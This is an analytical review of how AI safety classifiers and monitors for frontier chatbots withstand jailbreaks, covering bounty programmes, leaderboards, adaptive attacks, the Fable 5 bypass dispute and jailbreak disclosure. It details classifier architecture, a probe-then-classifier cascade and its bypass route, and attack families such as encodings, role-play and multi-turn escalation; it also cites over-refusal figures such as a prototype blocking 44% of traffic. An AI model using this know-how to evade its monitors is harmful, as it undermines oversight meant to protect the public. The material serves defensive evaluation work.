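Sharma and colleagues first trained prototype classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of ten such questions it got the model to answer. An answer counted if an automated grader found in it at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions, and nine got it to answer more than six.

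Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grader more than weaknesses in the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that happened to cover enough of the grader's checklist. One report did seem to answer every question, but this was because a fault in the installation let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

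The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot website, too much for practical use. The team then trained a version that used less compute, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds, to block help with chemical weapons. This version raised the share of real conversations refused by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

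The team tested this version on its 5,681 jailbreak attempts with unseen techniques. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% did, and no single technique got answers to all ten target questions. This is a strong result, with a small reservation about the thresholds. The team set them to catch as many attacks as possible in the jailbreak collection that these attempts came from, subject to limits on wrongful blocks, but an operator cannot tune thresholds on attacks that have yet to arrive.

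### How the 2026 production system works

Cunningham and colleagues describe a later system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, that does most of its screening inside the model. As the model processes an exchange, a linear probe uses the activations from all the model's layers to calculate a harm score at each token. The system keeps a running average of these scores so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm.

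If the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, so zero means harm is as likely as not, and higher numbers mean it is more likely. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.20, which still indicates harm. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.80, so the combined score indicates that harm is unlikely even though the probe's score was mildly positive.

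The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 go to the second classifier and about 50 are blocked, so the second classifier clears roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it checks. The probe can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges because its false alarms use only a little computing time and users never notice them. The whole system uses about 3.5% as much computing power as the older pair of classifiers.

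Averaging the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two language-model classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone. The team chose the weights that worked best on the test data for this comparison, but equal weights did almost as well.

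In the two-stage design, an exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the second classifier, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score low gets past both stages.

Training the probe involves a difficulty that does not arise for a classifier that sees only finished texts. The labels apply to whole exchanges, yet the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraphs and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half of the exchanges that begin this way carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error a weight:

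weight of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all tokens

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. A token with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

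The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the result. This figure includes any genuine attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly blocked would be no higher. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the original classifiers. But when they rebuilt the original design with newer thresholds, it flagged only 0.073%, and two intermediate systems flagged less than the production system did. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came before the probe was added.

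### Four systems under attack

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked four systems. The first was a rebuilt version of the original, with separate input and output classifiers. The second used a single exchange classifier. The third was a cascade, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth was the production system. Participants had eight target questions for each system, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious break when one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

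| System | Guarded model | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
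| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The paper does not report these intervals. They come from treating the breaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events. For 13 observed breaks, the 95% interval for the expected number is 6.9 to 22.2, and dividing by 695 thousand attempts gives 0.010 to 0.032 breaks per thousand attempts. For the production system's single break, the interval is 0.025 to 5.6, which gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts.

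The production system's break rate was about a quarter of the rebuilt original's, but the intervals mostly overlap. Together, the two systems had 14 serious breaks in 893,000 attempts. The production system received 22% of the attempts and had one of the breaks. If both systems were equally easy to break, it would have had one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The ranking of the four systems is therefore suggestive at best.

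Somewhat better evidence suggests that reading the request and the answer together was an improvement. The three systems that do this had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that does not. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split this favourable to these newer systems between 4% and 5% of the time. The systems were grouped after the results were known, which makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

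All these calculations also assume that attempts are independent, which they are not. A few skilled people may account for most of the breaks, and each sends thousands of queries while developing one idea, so the real uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

The organisers also changed the rules before the cascade test. They raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and stopped counting queries against a credit allowance. Better rewards and clearer instructions should produce more breaks. Participants who don't have to ration queries have less reason to be careful with them, which could make the rate per attempt look lower. The organisers also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. This may have discouraged participants from reporting attacks that answered six or seven,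 which would have counted as serious breaks. It is hard to say which way these changes skew the comparison overall.

The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because most of the protection in the earlier tests came from the classifiers. In those tests, a sample of the bounty programme's prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only refusal training and 0.5% of the time once it had both classifiers.

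According to a footnote, no single attack from the bounty programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can evidently run to more than half a million attempts and still miss an attack that better-equipped people can find. The production system may therefore have serious weaknesses beyond the single serious break found, which took its finder 30 hours.

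The prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. When the same basic design was rebuilt with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, four attacks got it to answer all eight questions at half detail. The rewards and questions had changed too, among other things, but some of the prototype's apparent strength surely came from refusing nearly half of all traffic.

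### An outside test with ready-made attacks

Anthropic ran these tests on its own systems, and few other developers publish comparable figures. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has put several companies' models through the same test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, appeals to false authority and text encodings. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them instead of copying them because companies tend to patch widely circulated prompts.

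The building blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand. Each combination had to pass three rounds in a given domain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

1. It had to succeed on at least half of eight harmful requests.
2. It had to succeed on at least half of 24 different requests.
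3. It had to succeed on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72 requests, or 54 of them.

A combination that passed the third round in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak. This definition is looser than "the vast majority of queries", but the test was stricter than most because half of the requests were technical and had little innocent use. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed.

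These are the results for the four newest models in the test, from July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

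The expert's combinations were far more successful than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations nearly always did well in the domains where random ones did. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten of the biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced against Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

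The dollar figures are rough. The headline costs divide the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The team also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and has to confirm that it is reliable. For Grok, this came to between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the random search had succeeded. In the cyber domain, the careful estimate is $206, almost nine times the $24 reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for the public. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and both put the models in the same order.

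Nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured, so the $14,200 is an estimate of the least that a random search would cost, based on the number of failed attempts. For example, if 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, since a share of 0.3% would produce 1,000 failures only about 5% of the time. At that share, an attacker would try more than 300 combinations on average before finding one that worked. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing. Because the figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched, it doesn't show whether a successful search against Claude Fable 5 would cost slightly more than $14,200 or far more.

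The graders probably made the weaker models look slightly better than they are. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If misses were equally likely on every request, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% criterion. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because the checkers read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes.

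The largest gap in the test is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which they call "dynamic". Even the follow-up messages in their multi-turn attacks were written in advance. They say that searching for attacks by trial and error against several models, for hundreds of requests, would have cost too much. They also acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that these models resist combinations of familiar tricks. The $14,200 figure does not apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

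FAR.AI's ranking also counts only missed attacks, so a model that refused every request would rank first. Claude Fable 5's resistance comes partly from classifiers that also block harmless requests. Anthropic says it gave these classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests close to the forbidden topics. When the biology classifier fires, Anthropic says, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. The user still gets an answer, so a wrongful block does less harm than a refusal would, but a biologist may have chosen Fable 5 for its greater biological capability.

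SC Media reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards first screen the model's activations and then use a classifier. This design is much the same as that of the production system Cunningham and colleagues tested. But FAR.AI tested complete products, in which the model itself is also trained to refuse, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the protection came from the classifiers.

### Adaptive attacks and the newest models

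*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives some idea of what a test with fixed attacks can miss. Franco tried both fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.04% of 46,956 attempts. An automated attacker that explored a tree of rewritten prompts, keeping the promising branches, succeeded on 5.0% of the requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

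This comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to feedback. One "attempt" with the tree search can include many prompts, so it had more chances per request than a fixed disguise, which is a single prompt. About half of the tree search's apparent successes (247 of 477, before the judges' final check) also came at its first step, when it had hardly any feedback to learn from. Some of its advantage must therefore come from having a language model reword the request persuasively, rather than from adapting afterwards.

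Most of the requests also fall outside the areas that the classifiers guard. They involve topics such as insults, misinformation and financial advice, where the model depends mainly on its own training. On cybersecurity requests, for which Fable 5 has classifiers, the tree search succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in the two main attack types. Among the prompts it did answer, the tree search worked about as often as it did on Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's lead under this attack therefore comes from declining to reply, which helps only if it still answers harmless requests.

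A newer model is not always harder to jailbreak. A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The classifiers probably did not cause the increase, because Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and the success rate on cybersecurity requests stayed close to 1%. The increase was largest for requests about topics such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime.

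For models released in November 2026, the best comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that also runs red-teaming contests and draws its attacks from them. It gives the chance that one attempt, which may take several turns, gets past the safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
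| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, about 50 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. At 5.7%, 12 would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that has failed ten times is likely to be one of the harder ones, so an attacker would probably need more attempts than this.

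Gray Swan's figures are consistent with the zeros in FAR.AI's test of the earlier GPT model. A break in Gray Swan's tracker means that one attack worked once, whereas a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test must work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A model can therefore let through one attempt in 70 without any single method working across a whole domain. Universal jailbreaks matter more for a novice who needs many correct answers in a row, but a single break may be enough for an expert who is missing one detail.

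### Open guard models on unfamiliar attacks

Developers without classifiers of their own can download an open guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. These do much worse when the attacks are unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on prompts from public benchmarks and on newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and that of Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points, although its overall scores were lower.

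The study suggests that the guards had overfitted to the public benchmarks, and that some may have been trained on the test prompts. Anyone choosing between these three by their public scores would have picked Qwen3Guard, which had the largest drop. The new prompts differed from the old ones in source, wording and method, so the figures do not isolate the effect of unseen attack types.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests for the effect of the source more directly, by leaving a whole dataset out of a classifier's training and testing on it. The classifiers did far worse than in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. According to the paper, even this test does not measure how well classifiers hold up against adaptive attackers.

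Detection also varies widely with the type of attack. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard let through 3% of prompts containing machine-optimised strings of odd text, 21% of those from a method that produces more natural wording, and nearly all the conversations from ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful subject gradually over several turns. Two other guards also missed nearly all of these conversations. The chatbot itself gave a harmful answer in only about 16% of them, but Llama Guard lowered that figure by just a tenth of a percentage point.

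A guard that reads one message at a time may see little evidence of an attack spread over several messages. *Conf-Guard* (2026) partly addresses this by setting thresholds for whole conversations, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble those used to set the threshold. To test it when that assumption is broken, the researchers set thresholds with ten attack strategies and tested on three others, including ActorAttack, all of which build up over several turns. The guarantee held for most of the underlying guards but failed for some, including Llama Prompt Guard 2.

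## How quickly do jailbreakers and defenders adapt to each other?

Developers keep changing their safeguards and attackers keep changing their methods, so a success rate measured one month may be out of date the next. How long each side takes to respond to the other also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests leading AI models, has timed the attackers' side. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

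### What the 10 minutes and 7 hours measured

The tester spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new one. Forcing an expert to develop a new jailbreak is an improvement, but it could disappear quickly. If somebody published the new jailbreak, other attackers could probably apply it within minutes, at least until the developer blocked it.

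Two models are also weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI does not name them, and they may come from different companies, so the increase may not show how quickly any one developer improved. In this comparison, UK AISI counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests it should have refused. The comparison does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

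UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, including one that took seven hours to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies reports success against every leading model, though with much more effort than before.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varied widely, even among recent models. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be much harder to break on biology than on other subjects, partly because developers often build extra monitoring for a single category of harm. A category with few innocent uses is also easier to block without hindering legitimate users.

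Attackers quickly broke open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off any separate classifier and cheaply remove the model's trained-in refusals. The developer cannot patch copies it doesn't control, so jailbreaks of these models in effect never get fixed.

More capable models were not much more robust. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort on defences seemed to matter far more.

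Even a classifier that nobody can break protects the public for only a limited time, because a less protected model may soon be able to do the same things. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for a capability before attackers can easily use it. In its report, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability, but the gap for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

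### The 2025 public challenge and newer models

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its constitutional classifiers. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The first person cleared all eight after five days. By then, according to the company, participants had sent more than 300,000 messages and spent a combined total of an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people eventually cleared every level, one with a universal jailbreak.

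The crowd took five days of calendar time, which can't be compared directly with the seven hours that one expert spent in UK AISI's test. A larger crowd would probably have finished sooner. Calendar time may matter more to an operator, though, because it measures how long a new defence lasts once everybody can attack it.

UK AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, apparently held out for much longer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. The total covers many people working in parallel on cyber misuse instead of biology, so dividing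 it by seven hours would not give a meaningful rate of improvement. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a less reassuring case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI opened it to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, after delaying a wider release at the government's request. By 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) had cited a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Someone therefore found the jailbreak at most 38 days after the first limited release, and possibly in testing before it.

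GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak. Gleave, as FAR.AI's chief executive, had good reason to know about that result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long the jailbreak took to develop and report no confirmation from OpenAI, so their claim is weaker evidence than a timed test. If the jailbreak is genuine, it supports FAR.AI's warning that fixed attacks can miss what an adaptive attacker would find.

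### When attackers study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with attackers able to study each defence first. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. When the researchers tuned general search methods against each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

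These results measure how often attacks succeed, not how quickly attackers adapt, and a product with several layers of safeguards may resist attacks for longer than a single published technique. Its developer can also ban accounts and change the defence during an attack, neither of which is possible with a published defence. But a few badly designed defences can't explain a gap as large as the one between near zero and 90%.

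Software now does part of the search for jailbreaks, as it did in Franco's tree search and in the expert attacks on Anthropic's cascade. FAR.AI's toolkit sent several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure, because an attacker can run a search overnight with only a few minutes of work. If a second model takes fewer expert hours to break than the first, the reason may be better tools rather than weaker safeguards. Testers would also have to record the cost of computing and the number of prompts.

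Attackers also save time by learning from one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A recruit who is taught a working method doesn't have to spend the hours it took to discover.

### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 gives unusually exact dates for a bypass and its repair in a working product. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop the public from using the model's most dangerous hacking skills.

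The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's earlier statement, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells government officials about a bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
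| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Users regain access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the formal order. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality. They then waited almost 19 days to get Fable 5 back.

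Amazon called two days after the public release, but its researchers may have needed less time than that. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive security programme, so its researchers could have started with knowledge of the related model.

#### What the bypass yielded

On 12 June Anthropic described the result as a small number of minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Its later account adds that Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

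This evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers very little that they could not already get. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome, but an outside expert, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

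A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had instead dismissed the problem as isolated. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. This suggests that if a model is unusually dangerous, even a minor bypass of its safeguards is a reason to worry, and may matter more as a warning of larger ones than for what it let through.

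The two sides could therefore agree on what Amazon had found and still disagree about how to respond. Anthropic had evidence that the bypass was narrow, but no test can show that the next one will be narrow too. The government had reason to be cautious, but withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would probably mean withdrawing every model.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that within days someone had got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* summarises a separate dispute, in which a well-known jailbreaker claimed success and Anthropic replied that he had not got past its independent classifiers. Part of the disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. A user who gets the model to ignore its refusal training has jailbroken it in one sense, even if a classifier would still block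 the most dangerous answers. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

#### How severe was it?

After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners drafted a scale for such arguments, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
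- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is that a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because any scanner can find it.

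Under this rule, Amazon's bypass would start at CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right, though assessors can raise a score that seems to understate the real danger. Anthropic drafted the scale and had just spent more than two weeks arguing that this bypass was minor, so agreement from Amazon or the government would carry more weight than Anthropic's own rating. Anthropic's list of uses also puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5's classifiers should normally block, so the bypass could have been a real failure of the classifiers and still have given an attacker almost no help.

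#### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

The 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. It does not measure how well the classifier would block a variation, which an adaptive attacker would try next. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Some of the improvement could therefore come from blocking more requests of every kind in that area.

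The 19 days between Amazon's call and the announcement are best read as an upper limit on the time needed to train and check the new classifier. Negotiation and government testing may have taken up much of that time. Willison (2026) noted reports in mid-June that the heads of Anthropic's red team and safeguards were meeting Commerce Department officials in Washington.

### Learning from a few examples

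A developer that has seen a jailbreak can sometimes block others like it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for doing this with very few examples. In the most effective method, a language model writes many attacks similar to an observed jailbreak, and the defender uses them to fine-tune a classifier that screens the chatbot's inputs.

Given only one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of new variants more than 15-fold. If 48% of attacks had worked beforehand, a 240-fold cut would leave 0.2% working and a 15-fold cut would leave 3.2%, which is 16 times as many. An attacker who slightly changes a blocked jailbreak faces something like the 15-fold cut, and he can keep making changes until one works.

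The method also doesn't help against a jailbreak that the defender hasn't seen yet. Training on a few examples lets the defender fix a known jailbreak faster, but how soon a jailbreak is discovered after its first use depends on monitoring and on people reporting it.

Developers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this explanation because a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both positions may be right about different repairs, since adding examples to a classifier is a small job, while teaching the main model to better judge a whole category of requests could easily take months.

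In an account of its work with the US and UK government institutes, Anthropic says it patched several weaknesses that their testers found in early classifiers. But one universal jailbreak evaded its usual detection methods so thoroughly that the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Fixing an underlying weakness can therefore take longer than patching a并known attack. If a jailbreak exploits something the classifier cannot detect, training on more examples may only help against versions already known.

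### Finding out about a jailbreak

Bounties are one way to hear about jailbreaks early, because they give skilled people a reason to report a method instead of publishing or selling it. Developers can also run them before criminals take an interest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists a bounty programme as a layer of defence, along with offline monitoring and rapid response.

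According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers in August 2026 with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher first had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements may stop the researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, so a fix at one company may not lead to a fix at another.

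Even a report of a serious jailbreak can go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. When he and Gleave published their article nine months later, he had received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but a researcher who gets no answer can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

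Anthropic opened a more accessible reporting channel after the Fable 5 dispute. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Fortune (2026) describes plans for a shared playbook with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which might help companies warn each other.

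Monitoring can reveal jailbreaks that nobody reports. A sudden increase in unusual requests, or in near misses by a classifier, may be the first sign that a new method is spreading. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that its staff can study past jailbreaks. When they learn of a new method, they can search this data for earlier uses, but any from more than a month before may be gone.

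The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a monitoring failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During those 11 months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not screen any traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

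These contractors were not anonymous members of the public, but many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even a low-level threat. Any of the 50,000 who wanted help with a biological weapon would have had to get past only the model's own training. Tests that measure how long the classifiers take to break would not have revealed this, because they all start with the classifiers switched on.

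### Measured times to break and fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each company takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Without such figures, times to break are much easier to find than times to fix. The table combines the cases above with the 30-hour break of Anthropic's production system. The rows do not form a trend because their units differ. An empty cell means no time has been published.

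| Case | Time to break | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | |
| UK AISI's later model, biological misuse | More than 7 hours of expert time | |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 5 days, with about 3,700 hours of work in total | |
| Anthropic's production system, one serious break | 30 hours of the finder's time | |
| Fable 5, universal cyber jailbreak | None known by 30 June 2026, after thousands of hours | |
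| Fable 5, Amazon's narrow bypass | Reported 2 days after release | At most 19 days from Amazon's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, universal cyber jailbreak | At most 38 days from limited release | |
| Anthropic's classifiers switched off for contractors | No break needed | About 11 months |

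## Which lessons from speech carry over to jailbreaks?

Speech anti-spoofing has a much longer record than jailbreak defence, but a result from speech is a guide to jailbreaks only if its cause is also present there. No published study appears to compare spoofing detectors with jailbreak classifiers, so the comparisons below are inferences from two separate literatures. The nearest published parallel is with malware. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) likens jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which also faces a stream of new attacks, and borrows regular retraining from malware research as a remedy.

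### Scores on familiar attacks

Piet and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak detector performs worse over time. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Speech detectors likewise do well on the kind of fakes they trained on and worse on others.

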